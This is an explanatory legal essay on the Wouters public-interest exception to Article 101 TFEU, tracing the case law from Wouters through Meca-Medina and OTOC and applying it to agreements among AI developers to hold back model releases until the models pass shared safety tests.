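# The public-interest exception to Article 101 in EU competition law, from Wouters to the Superleague rulings, and its use for AI release agreements

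## How EU law judges agreements between competitors

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between EU Member States. Its usual targets are cartels, in which competitors fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, but its wording is broad enough to cover agreements made for better reasons. Since its 2002 *Wouters* judgment on a Dutch bar rule, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has allowed some private rules to fall outside the prohibition when they pursue a legitimate public objective by necessary and proportionate means. Lawyers call this the Wouters exception.

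Suppose several rival AI developers agree not to release any new model until it passes a shared test, such as whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each gives up the chance to reach the market first, but no longer has to fear that a less careful rival will. May they make that agreement, and would its safety purpose take it outside EU competition law? Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers. They described a tension between the worry in AI governance that a race between companies will lead them to neglect safety and the aim of competition law, which is to keep companies competing.

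### The parts of Article 101

The prohibition in Article 101(1) has three conditions, which the CJEU listed in *ROGON* (Case C-428/23, 2026), a dispute between players' agents and the German football federation. There must be an agreement or concerted practice between undertakings, or a decision by an association of undertakings. That conduct must be liable to affect trade between Member States. It must also have the restriction of competition as its object or effect.

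An *undertaking* is any entity engaged in an economic activity, which means offering goods or services on a market. Its legal form and whether it seeks a profit are irrelevant, so a non-profit laboratory that sells access to its models is an undertaking. Companies in the same group do not count as independent of each other, as Hua and Belfield point out, so Google and its subsidiary DeepMind can agree on release dates without concern about Article 101.

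An *association of undertakings* brings undertakings together, as a bar, a federation or a trade association does. It need not trade on its own account. The German federation in *ROGON* is an umbrella body for 27 football associations, whose members include clubs that sell tickets, sponsorship and merchandise. The CJEU considered this enough to make the federation an association of undertakings. A private body falls outside Article 101 when it exercises regulatory power that a state has expressly conferred on it, in the general interest and under the state's effective control. The German federation had no such power. The German government told the Court that the legislature had never expressly authorised it.

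Article 101(1) covers three forms of coordination. An *agreement* requires only that the firms share an intention to behave in a certain way, so a gentlemen's agreement counts. The facts of the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) show how informal an agreement can be. On 7 April 2020, while Portuguese football was suspended because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the presidents of the first-division clubs met by videoconference and agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract because of the pandemic. The league announced the rule in a press release the same day, and second-division clubs joined the next day.

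A *decision by an association* is typically a set of rules that a body adopts for its members, like the German federation's regulations on the use of players' agents. In a *concerted practice*, firms reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. AI developers who kept one another informed of their launch plans and timed their own launches accordingly could be engaging in a concerted practice, even if they had promised nothing.

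None of the three forms covers a decision that a firm takes alone. The competition rules rest on the premise, which the CJEU repeated in *Tondela*, that each firm must determine its market policy independently. A developer that publishes its own release test and sticks to it has not coordinated with anyone, even if its rivals later adopt something similar for their own reasons. Hua and Belfield considered OpenAI's "Assist Clause", the company's pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that is ahead in building very advanced AI. They advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to make the same pledge, because such contact could turn several unilateral commitments into an agreement. They also warned that the infringement can begin when the companies agree to be bound, even if they never carry out the plan.

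Firms can rarely avoid Article 101 by relying on the *effect on trade* condition. Even rules confined to one country can meet it if they reinforce the division of the EU market along national lines. In *ROGON* the CJEU found it sufficient that the German rules might deter agents established in other Member States from offering their services in Germany. Developers sell access to leading AI models across the whole EU, so an agreement to withhold them would easily meet the condition.

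An agreement can restrict competition by *object* or by *effect*. A restriction by object is coordination harmful enough by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects on competition. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if an authority or claimant shows that it has actual or potential restrictive effects. The treaty's list of examples includes agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment, and a promise to hold back a finished model looks much like one of those. Hua and Belfield count output limits as restrictions by object, along with payments to competitors to delay a product launch. A competition lawyer would therefore worry first about how a court would classify a release agreement. The resemblance does not settle the classification, because a court would also consider the agreement's context and aims.

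Article 101(3) exempts an otherwise prohibited agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must also impose only restrictions that are indispensable to those gains, and must not enable the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

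### The order of analysis

A court or authority that follows the case law would put these questions to a release agreement:

1. Is there coordination between undertakings, or a decision by an association of undertakings, that may affect trade between Member States? If each developer acts alone, Article 101 has no application.
2. Does the coordination restrict competition by object? If it does, the analysis jumps to question 5.
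3. If it does not, does it restrict competition by effect? If the answer is again no, the agreement is lawful.
4. If it restricts competition by effect, does the Wouters exception apply? If so, the agreement falls outside Article 101(1).
5. If the exception does not apply, does the agreement meet the conditions of Article 101(3)? If it fails any of them, it is unlawful.

Later sections take up each of these steps in detail.

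The classification is important because an agreement that restricts competition by object skips from question 2 to question 5. In *Tondela* the CJEU confirmed that a court examines an agreement's object before its effects, and that the Wouters exception is not available for agreements that restrict competition by object. The Court also repeated that pursuing legitimate objectives is not decisive at the object stage. AI developers therefore could not answer a charge of restriction by object simply by pointing to the danger of biological weapons. A court would consider their safety purpose in its own right only at question 4, which it reaches only if it finds no restriction by object at question 2.

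It also matters whether a justification succeeds at question 4 or at question 5, because the tests differ. At question 4, the parties have to show that their agreement pursues a legitimate objective by proportionate means, and so falls outside Article 101(1). They do not have to show efficiency gains or a better or cheaper product for anyone. That suits a safety rule well, since the people it protects may never have bought anything from the developers. If the agreement falls inside Article 101(1), the developers would need to satisfy all four conditions of the exemption in Article 101(3), including the fair share for consumers. They would also bear the burden of proving that they meet those conditions, whereas an authority or claimant has to prove an infringement of Article 101(1).

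Hua and Belfield focused mainly on the exemption and on ways to cooperate without restrictive effects. They mentioned *Wouters* in a footnote as another way to fall outside Article 101(1), and noted that the rule in that case had a public-law character that an agreement like the Assist Clause lacks. They wrote in 2021, before the Court ruled in December 2023 that the exception does not cover restrictions by object.

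### Who decides

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the main procedural law in this field, makes agreements lawful or unlawful under Article 101 (which it calls by its old number, 81) without a prior decision by any authority. Developers who plan a joint release test must therefore judge its legality themselves and bear the risk of being wrong. Firms cannot demand a declaration that Article 101 does not apply to their agreement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may issue one only on its own initiative and where the EU's public interest requires it. The Commission can also signal its position to a whole industry, as it did in April 2020, when it published a framework for cooperation between firms that was necessary to keep scarce essential goods in supply during the pandemic.

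The Commission, the competition authorities of the Member States and the national courts all apply Article 101 to individual agreements. When the Commission opens proceedings, the national authorities lose their competence over the case, and a national court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement. If an agreement may affect trade between Member States, the Council of the EU's regulation bars them from using their own competition law to prohibit it when it either does not restrict competition within the meaning of Article 101(1) or meets the conditions of Article 101(3).

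The CJEU gets involved in cases mostly through the *preliminary ruling*. A national court hearing a dispute may ask the CJEU how to interpret EU law. The CJEU answers and sends the case back, and the national court decides the dispute. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the press release on *Tondela*, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026). In both *Tondela* and *ROGON*, the CJEU therefore explained the tests at length but left the national court to decide whether the football rules passed them.

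The procedure is slow. The Portuguese competition authority issued its final decision against the clubs in April 2022, two years after the videoconference. The clubs appealed, the Portuguese court referred its questions in December 2023, and the CJEU answered on 30 April 2026, leaving the final classification open. However, the authority had already suspended the agreement for 90 days as an interim measure on 26 May 2020, seven weeks after the clubs struck it. Such an order could matter more than the final judgment to AI developers who plan to hold a model back for a few months.

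### Sanctions and reach

An agreement that infringes Article 101 is automatically void. This is a serious weakness for a release agreement even if no authority ever investigates it, because a developer that broke its promise and launched early could argue in any court in the EU that the promise had no legal force.

The Commission can order the firms to end the infringement and can fine them if they acted intentionally or negligently. The Council of the EU set the ceiling at 10% of a firm's total turnover in the preceding business year. Total turnover includes worldwide revenue from businesses unrelated to the infringement, such as the advertising income of a company that also develops AI. Within the ceiling, the amount depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a firm delays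 obeying an order. It has used both powers against technology companies, though in cases about dominance under Article 102. Hua and Belfield cite a fine of €4.3 billion on Google in 2018 and penalties of €1.5 million a day on Microsoft.

Setting up an association to run the test would not protect its members from liability for fines. If the infringement relates to the members' activities, the association can be fined up to 10% of the combined turnover of all members active on the affected market. If the association cannot pay, it must call on its members to contribute, and if they do not, the Commission can collect from individual members. A member is not liable if it did not carry out the unlawful decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced itself from it before the investigation began.

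Customers and competitors harmed by an infringement can also sue for damages in national courts, and the sums can exceed any fine. One British action against Mastercard sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, after a Commission decision that imposed no fine. Competitors can also complain to the Commission. Hua and Belfield thought a complaint from a developer that had fallen behind its rivals quite likely, especially if it had attended the early discussions and could hand over evidence.

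Some of these powers may change, because the Commission is revising the regulation. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned in late 2025 to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among the Member States no earlier than 2027.

EU competition law can apply to leading AI developers even though many have their headquarters in the United States or China. It covers an agreement made abroad if the firms implement it in the EU, or if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. The Commission can also hold a foreign parent company liable for an infringement by its European subsidiary. Hua and Belfield expected the Commission to have jurisdiction over most agreements between large AI companies, including one between two American firms, because the market for AI products is probably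 global and the companies have subsidiaries in Europe.

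## The Wouters judgment and the exception it created

The exception began with a quarrel over whether Dutch lawyers could go into partnership with accountants. It takes its name from one of the lawyers and its content from the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 19 February 2002* (2002) in Case C-309/99. (The European Court of Justice is another name for the CJEU, and the judgment mostly refers to Article 101 by its original number, 85.)

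### The ban and its challengers

The Bar of the Netherlands is a public body established by a 1952 statute, and every registered lawyer belongs to it. Its elected delegates may adopt binding regulations in the interests of "the proper practice of the profession". The government could annul a regulation that was contrary to law or to the public interest, but it could not write a replacement.

In 1993 the delegates used this power to regulate partnerships, meaning arrangements in which lawyers share profits and risks, or control, with others. Lawyers could form partnerships only with other lawyers or with members of professions the Bar had accredited, which were notaries, tax consultants and patent agents. The Bar named accountants as a profession with which partnerships were still prohibited.

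Mr Wouters was already a partner in the tax consultancy of Arthur Andersen and wanted to practise law in Rotterdam under the firm's name. Mr Savelbergh wanted to join forces with a tax subsidiary of Price Waterhouse. The Bar accepted tax consultants as partners, but both groups also included accountants, so in 1995 its local supervisory boards refused both men. The Amsterdam District Court sided with the Bar in 1997, holding that competition law did not apply to a public body of this kind. On appeal, the Dutch Council of State referred nine questions to the CJEU in August 1999. Besides asking about Article 101(1), it asked whether the Bar had abused a dominant position, whether the Bar could rely on a treaty rule that protects public services, whether the Netherlands had broken EU law by giving the Bar its powers, and whether the ban infringed the freedoms to set up a business and provide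 services across the EU.

According to the challengers, the Bar had raised no objection in principle to partnerships with accountants until 1991, when it was first asked to approve one, and it then changed its rules by an expedited procedure to ban them. Accountancy firms had become gigantic by then, and the head of the Bar compared a partnership between one of them and a law firm to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant. If the challengers were right, the Bar's purpose was to keep powerful newcomers out of the market for legal services, and the ban restricted competition by object.

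### The Court's reasoning

The Bar argued that competition law did not apply to it, because the Dutch legislature had created it under public law to serve the public interest. The Court disagreed (paragraphs 44 to 71). Lawyers are undertakings because they charge fees and bear the financial risks of their practices. The Bar's governing bodies consisted only of lawyers and were elected only by lawyers, and the statute did not tie the Bar's regulations to any specified public-interest criteria. The ban also influenced how lawyers behaved on the market. The Bar was therefore an association of undertakings when it adopted the ban, despite its public-law status. Its regulations would have counted as state measures, outside Article 101, only if the Dutch state had defined the public-interest criteria and kept the power to make the final decision on them.

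The Court then found that the ban restricted competition (paragraphs 86 to 94). Legal work for businesses increasingly requires an accountant as well, and a joint firm could offer both services in one place, perhaps at lower cost. Luxembourg's government had argued that the ban protected competition. The Court accepted that if the five firms that dominated accountancy could combine freely with law firms, far fewer independent firms might remain on the legal market. But it thought that "less extreme measures" than a ban on all partnerships with accountants, whatever the size of the firms, could have dealt with this danger. The ban was also liable to affect trade between Member States, because it covered the whole country and applied to visiting lawyers too (paragraphs 95 and 96).

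The Court discussed only the ban's adverse effect on competition and did not expressly rule on the claim that the ban had the object of restricting competition. *Wouters* is therefore a case about restrictive effects. This became important in 2023, when the Court held that the exception does not cover restrictions by object.

The Court had rejected all of the Bar's arguments by paragraph 96, but in paragraph 97 it held that not every decision that limits the parties' freedom of action necessarily falls within Article 101(1). A court must first take account of the overall context in which the association took the decision or in which the decision produces its effects, and in particular of its objectives. Here the objectives concerned the need for rules on organisation, qualifications, professional ethics, supervision and liability, which give clients and the administration of justice a guarantee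 that lawyers have integrity and experience. The court must then consider whether the restrictive effects are "inherent in the pursuit of those objectives".

The European Court of Justice applied this to the ban by comparing the two professions under Dutch law (paragraphs 98 to 106). Dutch lawyers had to act independently and solely in their client's interest, avoid any risk of a conflict of interest, and observe strict professional secrecy. Accountants had no comparable duties. Their work included certifying clients' accounts and giving outsiders an opinion on whether the accounts were reliable, and Dutch law did not hold them to the same secrecy as lawyers. A lawyer might advise on a transaction whose financial results accountants in the same partnership would later have to report and certify. The Court held that the Bar "was entitled to consider" that such a lawyer might no longer be able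 to give independent advice or keep the client's secrets.

The Bar could therefore reasonably regard the ban as necessary for the proper practice of the profession as the Netherlands organised it (paragraph 107). Even though other Member States allowed such partnerships, the Bar was entitled to consider that nothing less restrictive would achieve its aims under Dutch conditions (paragraph 108). The restrictive effects did not appear to go beyond what was necessary (paragraph 109), so the ban did not infringe Article 101(1) (paragraph 110). The Court added that if the ban restricted free movement at all, the same reasons justified it (paragraphs 122 and 123).

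### The exception, premise by premise

The argument of paragraphs 97 to 110 has this form:

1. Undertakings have made an agreement, or an association of undertakings has adopted a rule, that restricts competition.
2. In its context, the agreement or rule pursues a legitimate objective.
3. The restrictive effects are inherent in the pursuit of that objective.
4. The effects do not go beyond what is necessary to achieve it.
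5. The agreement or rule therefore falls outside Article 101(1), even though it restricts competition.

The Court did not list acceptable objectives, and the phrase "legitimate objective" comes from later cases. It also did not settle who may pursue such objectives. Paragraph 97 covers both agreements between undertakings and decisions of associations, although the decision in Wouters came from a body with statutory powers.

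Inherence was easy to establish, because keeping lawyers and accountants in separate firms necessarily deprives clients of joint firms. Necessity was the harder question, and the Court applied a lenient test. It held only that the Bar "could reasonably have considered" the ban necessary, a standard met by many rules that a court would not have chosen itself.

Several parts of the judgment show how light this review was. The Bar already had rules for partnerships with the professions it had accredited. Lawyers in such partnerships had to keep separate files and archives, register every document they passed to the other professional, and refuse cases that conflicted with the interests of that colleague's clients. The Court did not ask why these precautions would fail with accountants, or compare accountants with tax consultants, whom the Bar accepted. In paragraph 94, it rejected the ban as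 a way of protecting competition because milder measures could have achieved that aim, but in paragraph 108 it left the choice of measures for protecting professional ethics to the Bar. The Court also decided proportionality itself, although in a preliminary ruling it could have left that question to the Dutch court.

In their 2016 article *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?*, Janssen and Kloosterhuis called this a more marginal test than the one under Article 101(3) and noted that the Court did not repeat the word "reasonably" in later judgments. The test is stricter today, so firms relying on the exception now could not expect the deference that the Dutch Bar received.

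### The Advocate General's alternative

Seven months before the judgment, Advocate General Léger had advised the Court to uphold such a ban on different grounds. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges a reasoned but non-binding opinion on a case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Léger* (2001), he agreed that the Bar was an association of undertakings and that the ban restricted competition. He rejected the claim that the ban had the object of restricting competition, because the Dutch court had found that the Bar's aim was to safeguard lawyers' independence and loyalty, and the CJEU must accept a national court's findings of fact.

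The Bar, several governments and the European Commission wanted the Court to hold that rules of professional ethics fall outside Article 101(1). The Commission had taken this approach to the European patent agents' code of conduct in 1999. Léger reconstructed its reasoning as four questions: whether the rule restricts competition, whether it pursues a legitimate objective, whether it is necessary for that objective, and whether the profession applies it objectively and without discrimination. He advised against this test, which is very close to the one the Court adopted seven months later. In his view, it brought public-interest considerations into a provision about competition and would make the treaty's express exceptions largely redundant.

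He therefore concluded that the ban infringed Article 101(1), but found a justification in what is now Article 106(2) TFEU. Under that provision, the competition rules do not apply to undertakings entrusted with "services of general economic interest", such as postal delivery or electricity supply, in so far as the rules would obstruct their assigned tasks. The Bar could not use the provision because it offered no services on a market and so was not an undertaking, but its members could. Lawyers give people access to the law and the courts, Dutch statute gave them special rights and duties for that purpose, and they could not perform this task without independence and secrecy.

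Léger examined proportionality in more detail than the Court later did. He was not persuaded that disciplinary measures, contractual promises or internal barriers to information ("Chinese walls") could replace the ban. If a secret leaked inside a joint firm, he thought, it would be almost impossible to tell what the client had told the lawyer from what the client had told the accountant. But he wanted the Dutch court to examine whether the Bar had objective reasons to accept tax consultants, notaries and patent agents while refusing accountants. He also wanted it to consider how much weight to give a 1999 working-group report which, according to the challengers, had found a similar ban for notaries disproportionate.

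The Court cited Léger's analysis of the conflict between the two professions but moved it into Article 101(1). It did not explain why it preferred that provision, and it found it unnecessary to answer the question about public services. The choice matters for private groups because Article 106(2) protects only undertakings that a public authority has entrusted with a task. Competing AI developers without a public mandate therefore could not have relied on Article 106(2), whereas paragraph 97 does not, at least on its face, require such a mandate.

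### Three doctrines that resemble the exception

**Commercial ancillary restraints.** In *Métropole télévision* (Case T-112/99, 2001), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court (now the General Court), defined an ancillary restraint as one that is directly related and necessary to a main operation. If the main operation is lawful under Article 101(1), so is the restraint. The court used the example of a business owner who sells the business and promises not to compete with the buyer for some years. The promise restricts competition, but without it the seller could win the old customers back at once, and the sale would be pointless.

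The case concerned TPS, a new French pay-television service whose shareholders had given it the exclusive right to carry their popular free channels for ten years. They argued that TPS could not have entered the market otherwise, because its rival already held the rights to the best films and sport. The Court of First Instance replied that the test is whether the operation could take place at all, not whether it would succeed commercially, and that two other pay-television services had launched without exclusive rights to these channels. The European Court of Justice made the test even stricter in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), where MasterCard defended the fees that a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank. The Court held that a restraint is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely more difficult or less profitable. It found that a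 card system could function without these fees.

The Dutch ban would fail this test. It was not attached to any transaction, and lawyers can practise law in a country that lets them join accountants, as Germany did. A commercial ancillary restraint must make a business operation possible, whereas a restraint under the Wouters exception must serve a legitimate objective. The Court itself blurred this distinction in paragraph 109, citing *DLG*, a 1994 case about a farmers' purchasing cooperative that barred its members from joining competing organisations, to support its finding on necessity. Nagy (2024), in *The doctrine of ancillary restrictions as a delimitation tool*, observes that the Court applied a similar concept to professional ethics and some sporting rules, but never called those restrictions ancillary.

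**The American rule of reason.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on restrictive agreements, prohibits restraints of trade in sweeping terms and has no counterpart to Article 101(3). American courts therefore made the prohibition itself flexible. Under the rule of reason, they compare how an agreement promotes competition with how it harms it. In *Broadcast Music* (1979), owners of music rights sold joint licences at a common fee. As Nagy recounts, the US Supreme Court refused to condemn this automatically as price-fixing and called for a full analysis under the rule of reason.

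Both sides of that comparison concern competition. The Dutch Bar did not argue that its ban made the legal market more competitive, and the Court had rejected Luxembourg's argument that it did. A rule of reason would therefore not have helped the Bar. Léger said that the few European judgments that resemble the American approach also recognised competition as the only legitimate goal.

The Court of First Instance had in any case rejected the American method in *Métropole*, five months before *Wouters*. It held that a court may weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms only under Article 101(3), because that provision would otherwise lose much of its purpose. In words very similar to those of paragraph 97 of *Wouters*, it accepted that not every limit on the parties' freedom falls within Article 101(1) and that context matters. But by context it meant the economic setting,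 such as the products and the structure of the market. *Wouters* added the public purpose of a rule to that context.

**The exemption in Article 101(3).** An exemption requires economic gains of which consumers receive a fair share. The TPS exclusivity clause failed as an ancillary restraint, but the Commission accepted under Article 101(3) that exclusivity was indispensable for TPS to break into the market and that French viewers gained a wider choice of programmes. It objected only to the clause's ten-year length. An exemption can therefore rest on arguments about market success, which are irrelevant to whether a restraint is ancillary. The Dutch Bar made no such argument. It argued in part that the ban protected the administration of justice, which benefits people who never hire a lawyer.

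### What the exception rests on

The Court did not explain the legal basis of the exception, and the basis affects who can use it.

Richard Whish, a British competition lawyer and textbook author, proposed the name *regulatory ancillarity*. He and David Bailey argue that the restriction in *Wouters* was ancillary to the regulatory function of giving guarantees to clients and to the administration of justice. Their account has the same structure as the commercial doctrine, with a regulatory task in place of the transaction. It fits the facts well, since the Bar regulated a profession under a statute. Janssen and Kloosterhuis place Whish and Bailey among those who require some government involvement in addition to a public-interest purpose. If that is right, competitors who appoint themselves regulators of their own market do not qualify.

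Giorgio Monti looked instead to the law on free movement. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the Court had allowed Member States to keep trade barriers that were necessary for "mandatory requirements" such as consumer protection, although the treaty's list of exceptions did not mention them. On Monti's reading, the Court brought public policy into competition cases in a similar way. Two paragraphs of *Wouters* offer some support for this. Paragraph 97 cites *Reisebüro Broede*, a free-movement case about a law that reserved debt recovery through the courts for lawyers, and paragraph 122 applies the same reasons to both competition and free movement.

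One difficulty for Monti's reading is that free-movement justifications developed mainly for states, which answer to the public. Léger quoted a fellow Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, who thought private firms should be presumed to act in their own interest when they make agreements with each other. Paragraph 120 partly meets this difficulty, because the Court recalled there that the free-movement rules also bind private organisations that regulate work or services collectively. It then considered whether the Bar's ban was justified on the same basis. Monti's reading is the most generous to private groups, because it depends far more on what a rule is for and how it works than on who made it.

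Janssen and Kloosterhuis start from the economic point that clients can rarely judge the quality of legal advice, even after receiving it. When buyers cannot judge quality, they tend to choose the cheapest offer, so good providers cannot earn enough to stay and average quality falls, as in the standard example of the used-car market. Professional rules can correct this market failure, which benefits consumers. On this view, the benefits at stake in *Wouters* are largely those that Article 101(3) already recognises, and the case looks much less exceptional.

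The Court's reasoning did not fit this account in two ways. First, the Court had also relied on the administration of justice, and in a 2014 case about minimum prices for Italian road haulage it considered road safety. Both go beyond the interests of customers. Second, it had applied a lighter test than that of Article 101(3). Janssen and Kloosterhuis explained both differences by the role of the legislature. A parliament that gives a professional body the task of regulating its members has already weighed competition against the risks to the public, so a court need only check the body's decisions lightly. They found support in a 2014 General Court judgment, which held that the French pharmacists' association could not rely on *Wouters* because it had gone beyond the tasks that French law assigned to it.

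This account explains the leniency better than its rivals do, but it attributes a good deal to the Dutch legislature. The 1952 statute did not mention accountants. It required only that regulations serve the proper practice of the profession, and the Court held that this was not a specified public-interest criterion. If parliament did any weighing, it did so in very general terms. The account also rests on only a handful of cases, an acknowledged limitation, and has to set aside *Meca-Medina* (2006), in which the Court applied the exception to anti-doping rules in sport, as closer to the commercial doctrine. That judgment is the most awkward case for a theory that makes the legislature decisive, because the rules came from private sports bodies.

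### The objection from the treaty text

Neither Article 101 nor Article 106(2) mentions restrictions that serve a legitimate objective. The Competition Bulletin's 2013 commentary *Anticompetitive behaviour by professional regulators* described the Wouters exception as an unwritten exemption that cuts across the express wording of Article 101(1). Léger similarly complained that if a court can excuse a restriction when applying the prohibition itself, the parties have little reason to satisfy the treaty's conditions for excusing it.

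One reply is that the Court has never read the prohibition literally. The rule on ancillary restraints does not appear in the text either, and no one proposes to outlaw every promise by the seller of a business not to compete with the buyer. Léger answered that the main agreement in those cases was good for competition, so the Court was still interpreting the words "restriction of competition". That reasoning does not apply to a rule that the Court has found to reduce competition but excuses for the sake of legal ethics.

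Another reply rests on how the law worked in 2002, when only the Commission could grant an exemption and the parties normally had to notify their agreement first. The German government objected that it made no sense for national professional rules to depend on the Commission's approval, and that all such rules would come into question. The Court answered that the Commission could exempt whole categories of rules at once, but the Court avoided the problem by placing the ban outside Article 101(1). Léger suspected that the Commission, too, wanted to avoid notifications from every professional body in Europe. This may well explain why the exception arose, but as Janssen and Kloosterhuis point out, it cannot explain why the Court kept the exception after May 2004, when national courts and authorities gained the power to apply Article 101(3) themselves.

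The most principled defence accepts that Article 101 has no place for such concerns and bases the exception on something outside it, so their absence from the text is not a problem. Komninos (2005), in *Non-competition Concerns*, argued that courts should keep the public interest "at arm's length" from competition analysis and balance it against Article 101 as a whole, as they do with other conflicts between constitutional norms. He particularly wanted to keep it out of Article 101(3), which might become too imprecise for national judges to apply directly if they had to weigh environmental, employment or cultural policy under it. This defence is hard to reconcile with *Wouters* itself, where the Court presented its reasoning as an application of Article 101(1) and held that the ban did not infringe it.

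Léger thought that no exception outside the text was necessary, because Article 101(3) could take some account of social concerns and the public interest, and Article 106(2) could deal with the rest. This was tidier, but it would have let bodies with no public mandate justify their public-interest rules only under Article 101(3). The Court did not return to his approach. In a 2013 case about compulsory training for Portuguese accountants, it could have condemned the rules without endorsing *Wouters*, but it applied the exception anyway and found that the rules went too far. The Competition Bulletin concluded that the doctrine was more firmly established, though its legal basis was no clearer than before.

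## From Meca-Medina to 2022: sport and professional bodies

The CJEU considered the exception in five more cases before the end of 2022. In the first, it upheld the anti-doping rules of private sports bodies. The other four concerned rules for accountants, geologists, hauliers and lawyers, made by bodies with a basis in national law. The Court did not itself uphold the restriction in any of these four cases.

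### Two swimmers and a threshold

On 31 January 1999 David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming World Cup race in Brazil. Both tested positive for nandrolone, a banned anabolic substance. The human body can produce a little nandrolone, so the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and the international swimming federation treated it as doping in men only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina's sample contained 9.7 nanograms per millilitre and Majcen's 3.9. The federation suspended both men for four years, the normal minimum for a first offence.

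In January 2000, experiments showed that eating certain foods, such as boar meat, could push the body's own production above the limit. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which had confirmed the bans, reconsidered the case and cut them to two years in May 2001. A week later the swimmers complained to the European Commission. They alleged that the IOC and its 27 accredited laboratories had fixed the limit through a concerted practice, and that the limit had no scientific basis and could exclude innocent athletes.

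The Commission rejected the complaint, partly on the basis of *Wouters*. In 2004 the Court of First Instance upheld that decision on a simpler ground. It held that a ban on doping rests on purely sporting considerations and has nothing to do with economic activity. Purely sporting rules fall outside the law on free movement, so the court concluded that they must also fall outside competition law.

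This category of *purely sporting rules* was much narrower than that reasoning implied. It goes back to *Walrave* (1974), where the CJEU said the prohibition of nationality discrimination did not affect the composition of national teams. In *Donà* (1976), a challenge to Italian rules that kept most foreigners out of professional football, the CJEU allowed the exclusion of foreign players only from certain matches, for non-economic reasons connected with the particular nature and context of those matches. Pijetlovic (2016), in *EU Competition Law and Organisational Rules*, finds it difficult to think of any rule that would qualify in practice apart from nationality rules for national teams. The offside rule and the dimensions of a tennis court fall outside EU law for a different reason, namely that they have no economic effect.

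In *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the European Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on appeal. The Court held that even if a rule escapes the free-movement provisions because it is purely sporting, it may still infringe the competition provisions, which have their own conditions. The lower court had not checked whether the anti-doping rules met those conditions. By the same logic, AI developers could not take a release agreement outside Article 101 merely by calling it a safety measure.

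### A stricter test, leniently applied

The CJEU then decided the swimmers' challenge itself. It applied the *Wouters* test but made proportionality an express part of it, asking whether the restrictive effects are inherent in the pursuit of the rule's objectives "and are proportionate to them". It also dropped the lenient wording of *Wouters*.

The Court accepted that the rules aimed to keep competition fair, which included protecting equal chances, athletes' health and ethical values in sport. A ban on doping needs penalties to enforce it, so the Court considered their effect on athletes' freedom to be, in principle, inherent in the rules. But an unjustified penalty could shut an athlete out of competition. The Court therefore held that anti-doping rules could be excessive if they drew the line between guilt and innocence in the wrong place or punished too severely.

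The Court examined the limit in some detail. In the studies published at the time, average natural production was 20 times lower than the limit, and the highest value observed was nearly a third below it. The swimmers replied that an expert had reported the risk from boar meat as early as 1993. The Court answered that nobody had shown that most of the scientific community had confirmed this risk at the relevant time. The relevant knowledge was what scientists knew when the sports bodies adopted the rules or, at the latest, when they applied them to the swimmers in 1999.

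An agreed limit on the capabilities an AI model may have at release would also rest on incomplete science, and this part of *Meca-Medina* suggests that later research would not make the limit unlawful in retrospect. Developers would still have to justify each new application of the limit on the evidence available at the time, so they could not rely on the judgment to keep an outdated one.

The Court did not examine the length of the bans, because the swimmers had not argued that the penalties were excessive. They had also not said where the doping threshold should have been set. Because they were challenging the Commission's refusal to act on a complaint, they had to show that it had made a manifest error of assessment about the threshold. So although *Meca-Medina* establishes that courts must review penalties, it gives little guidance on how severe they may be.

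The swimmers had also argued that the IOC adopted excessive rules to protect its own economic interests. The Court made no finding about the IOC's motives and instead examined whether the restrictions were necessary. A commercial benefit to the rule-maker was evidently not enough to defeat the defence. That matters for AI developers, who would gain commercially from a release agreement with their rivals even if they sincerely wanted it for safety.

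The judgment is also the best early precedent for private groups. Janssen and Kloosterhuis set it aside partly because they think the Court considered the interests of professional sport rather than those of consumers or the public. But the Court's list of objectives included athletes' health, which seems as much a public interest as the integrity of lawyers.

### Accountants and geologists

After *Meca-Medina* the Court did not apply the exception again until 2013, and it had been unclear whether *Wouters* would lead to further cases or remain isolated, according to the Competition Bulletin. The 2013 case, *OTOC*, concerned the Portuguese Order of Chartered Accountants, to which every chartered accountant in the country had to belong. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *EU law precludes a professional association from imposing on its members* (2013),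 accountants had to earn an average of 35 training credits a year, including 12 from short courses on ethics and new legislation that only the Order could provide. Other training bodies could compete for the remaining credits only by offering longer courses and with the Order's approval.

To get the Order's approval, a rival had to apply at least three months before each session, pay a fee, and disclose its price and detailed programme. The Order sold the same kind of training but exempted its own sessions from approval. The Portuguese competition authority fined it in 2010.

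In the judgment, reprinted in a case bundle by the moot court competition CEEMC (2023), the Court accepted that compulsory training served a legitimate aim, the quality of accountants' services. But it held that reserving all short courses for the Order could not be necessary for quality, and that the Order could instead have checked its rivals' courses against criteria that were clearly defined, transparent, non-discriminatory and open to review. The Court also refused an exemption under Article 101(3), because the restrictions were not essential and allowed the Order to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the training market. It left the final findings about that market to the Portuguese court.

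The Order approved training providers while also competing with them. A release consortium would be in a similar position if its members decided whether a rival's model had passed the test. *OTOC* does not forbid such an arrangement outright, but it indicates that the minimum safeguards are published criteria that apply equally to members and outsiders, and a way to challenge a refusal.

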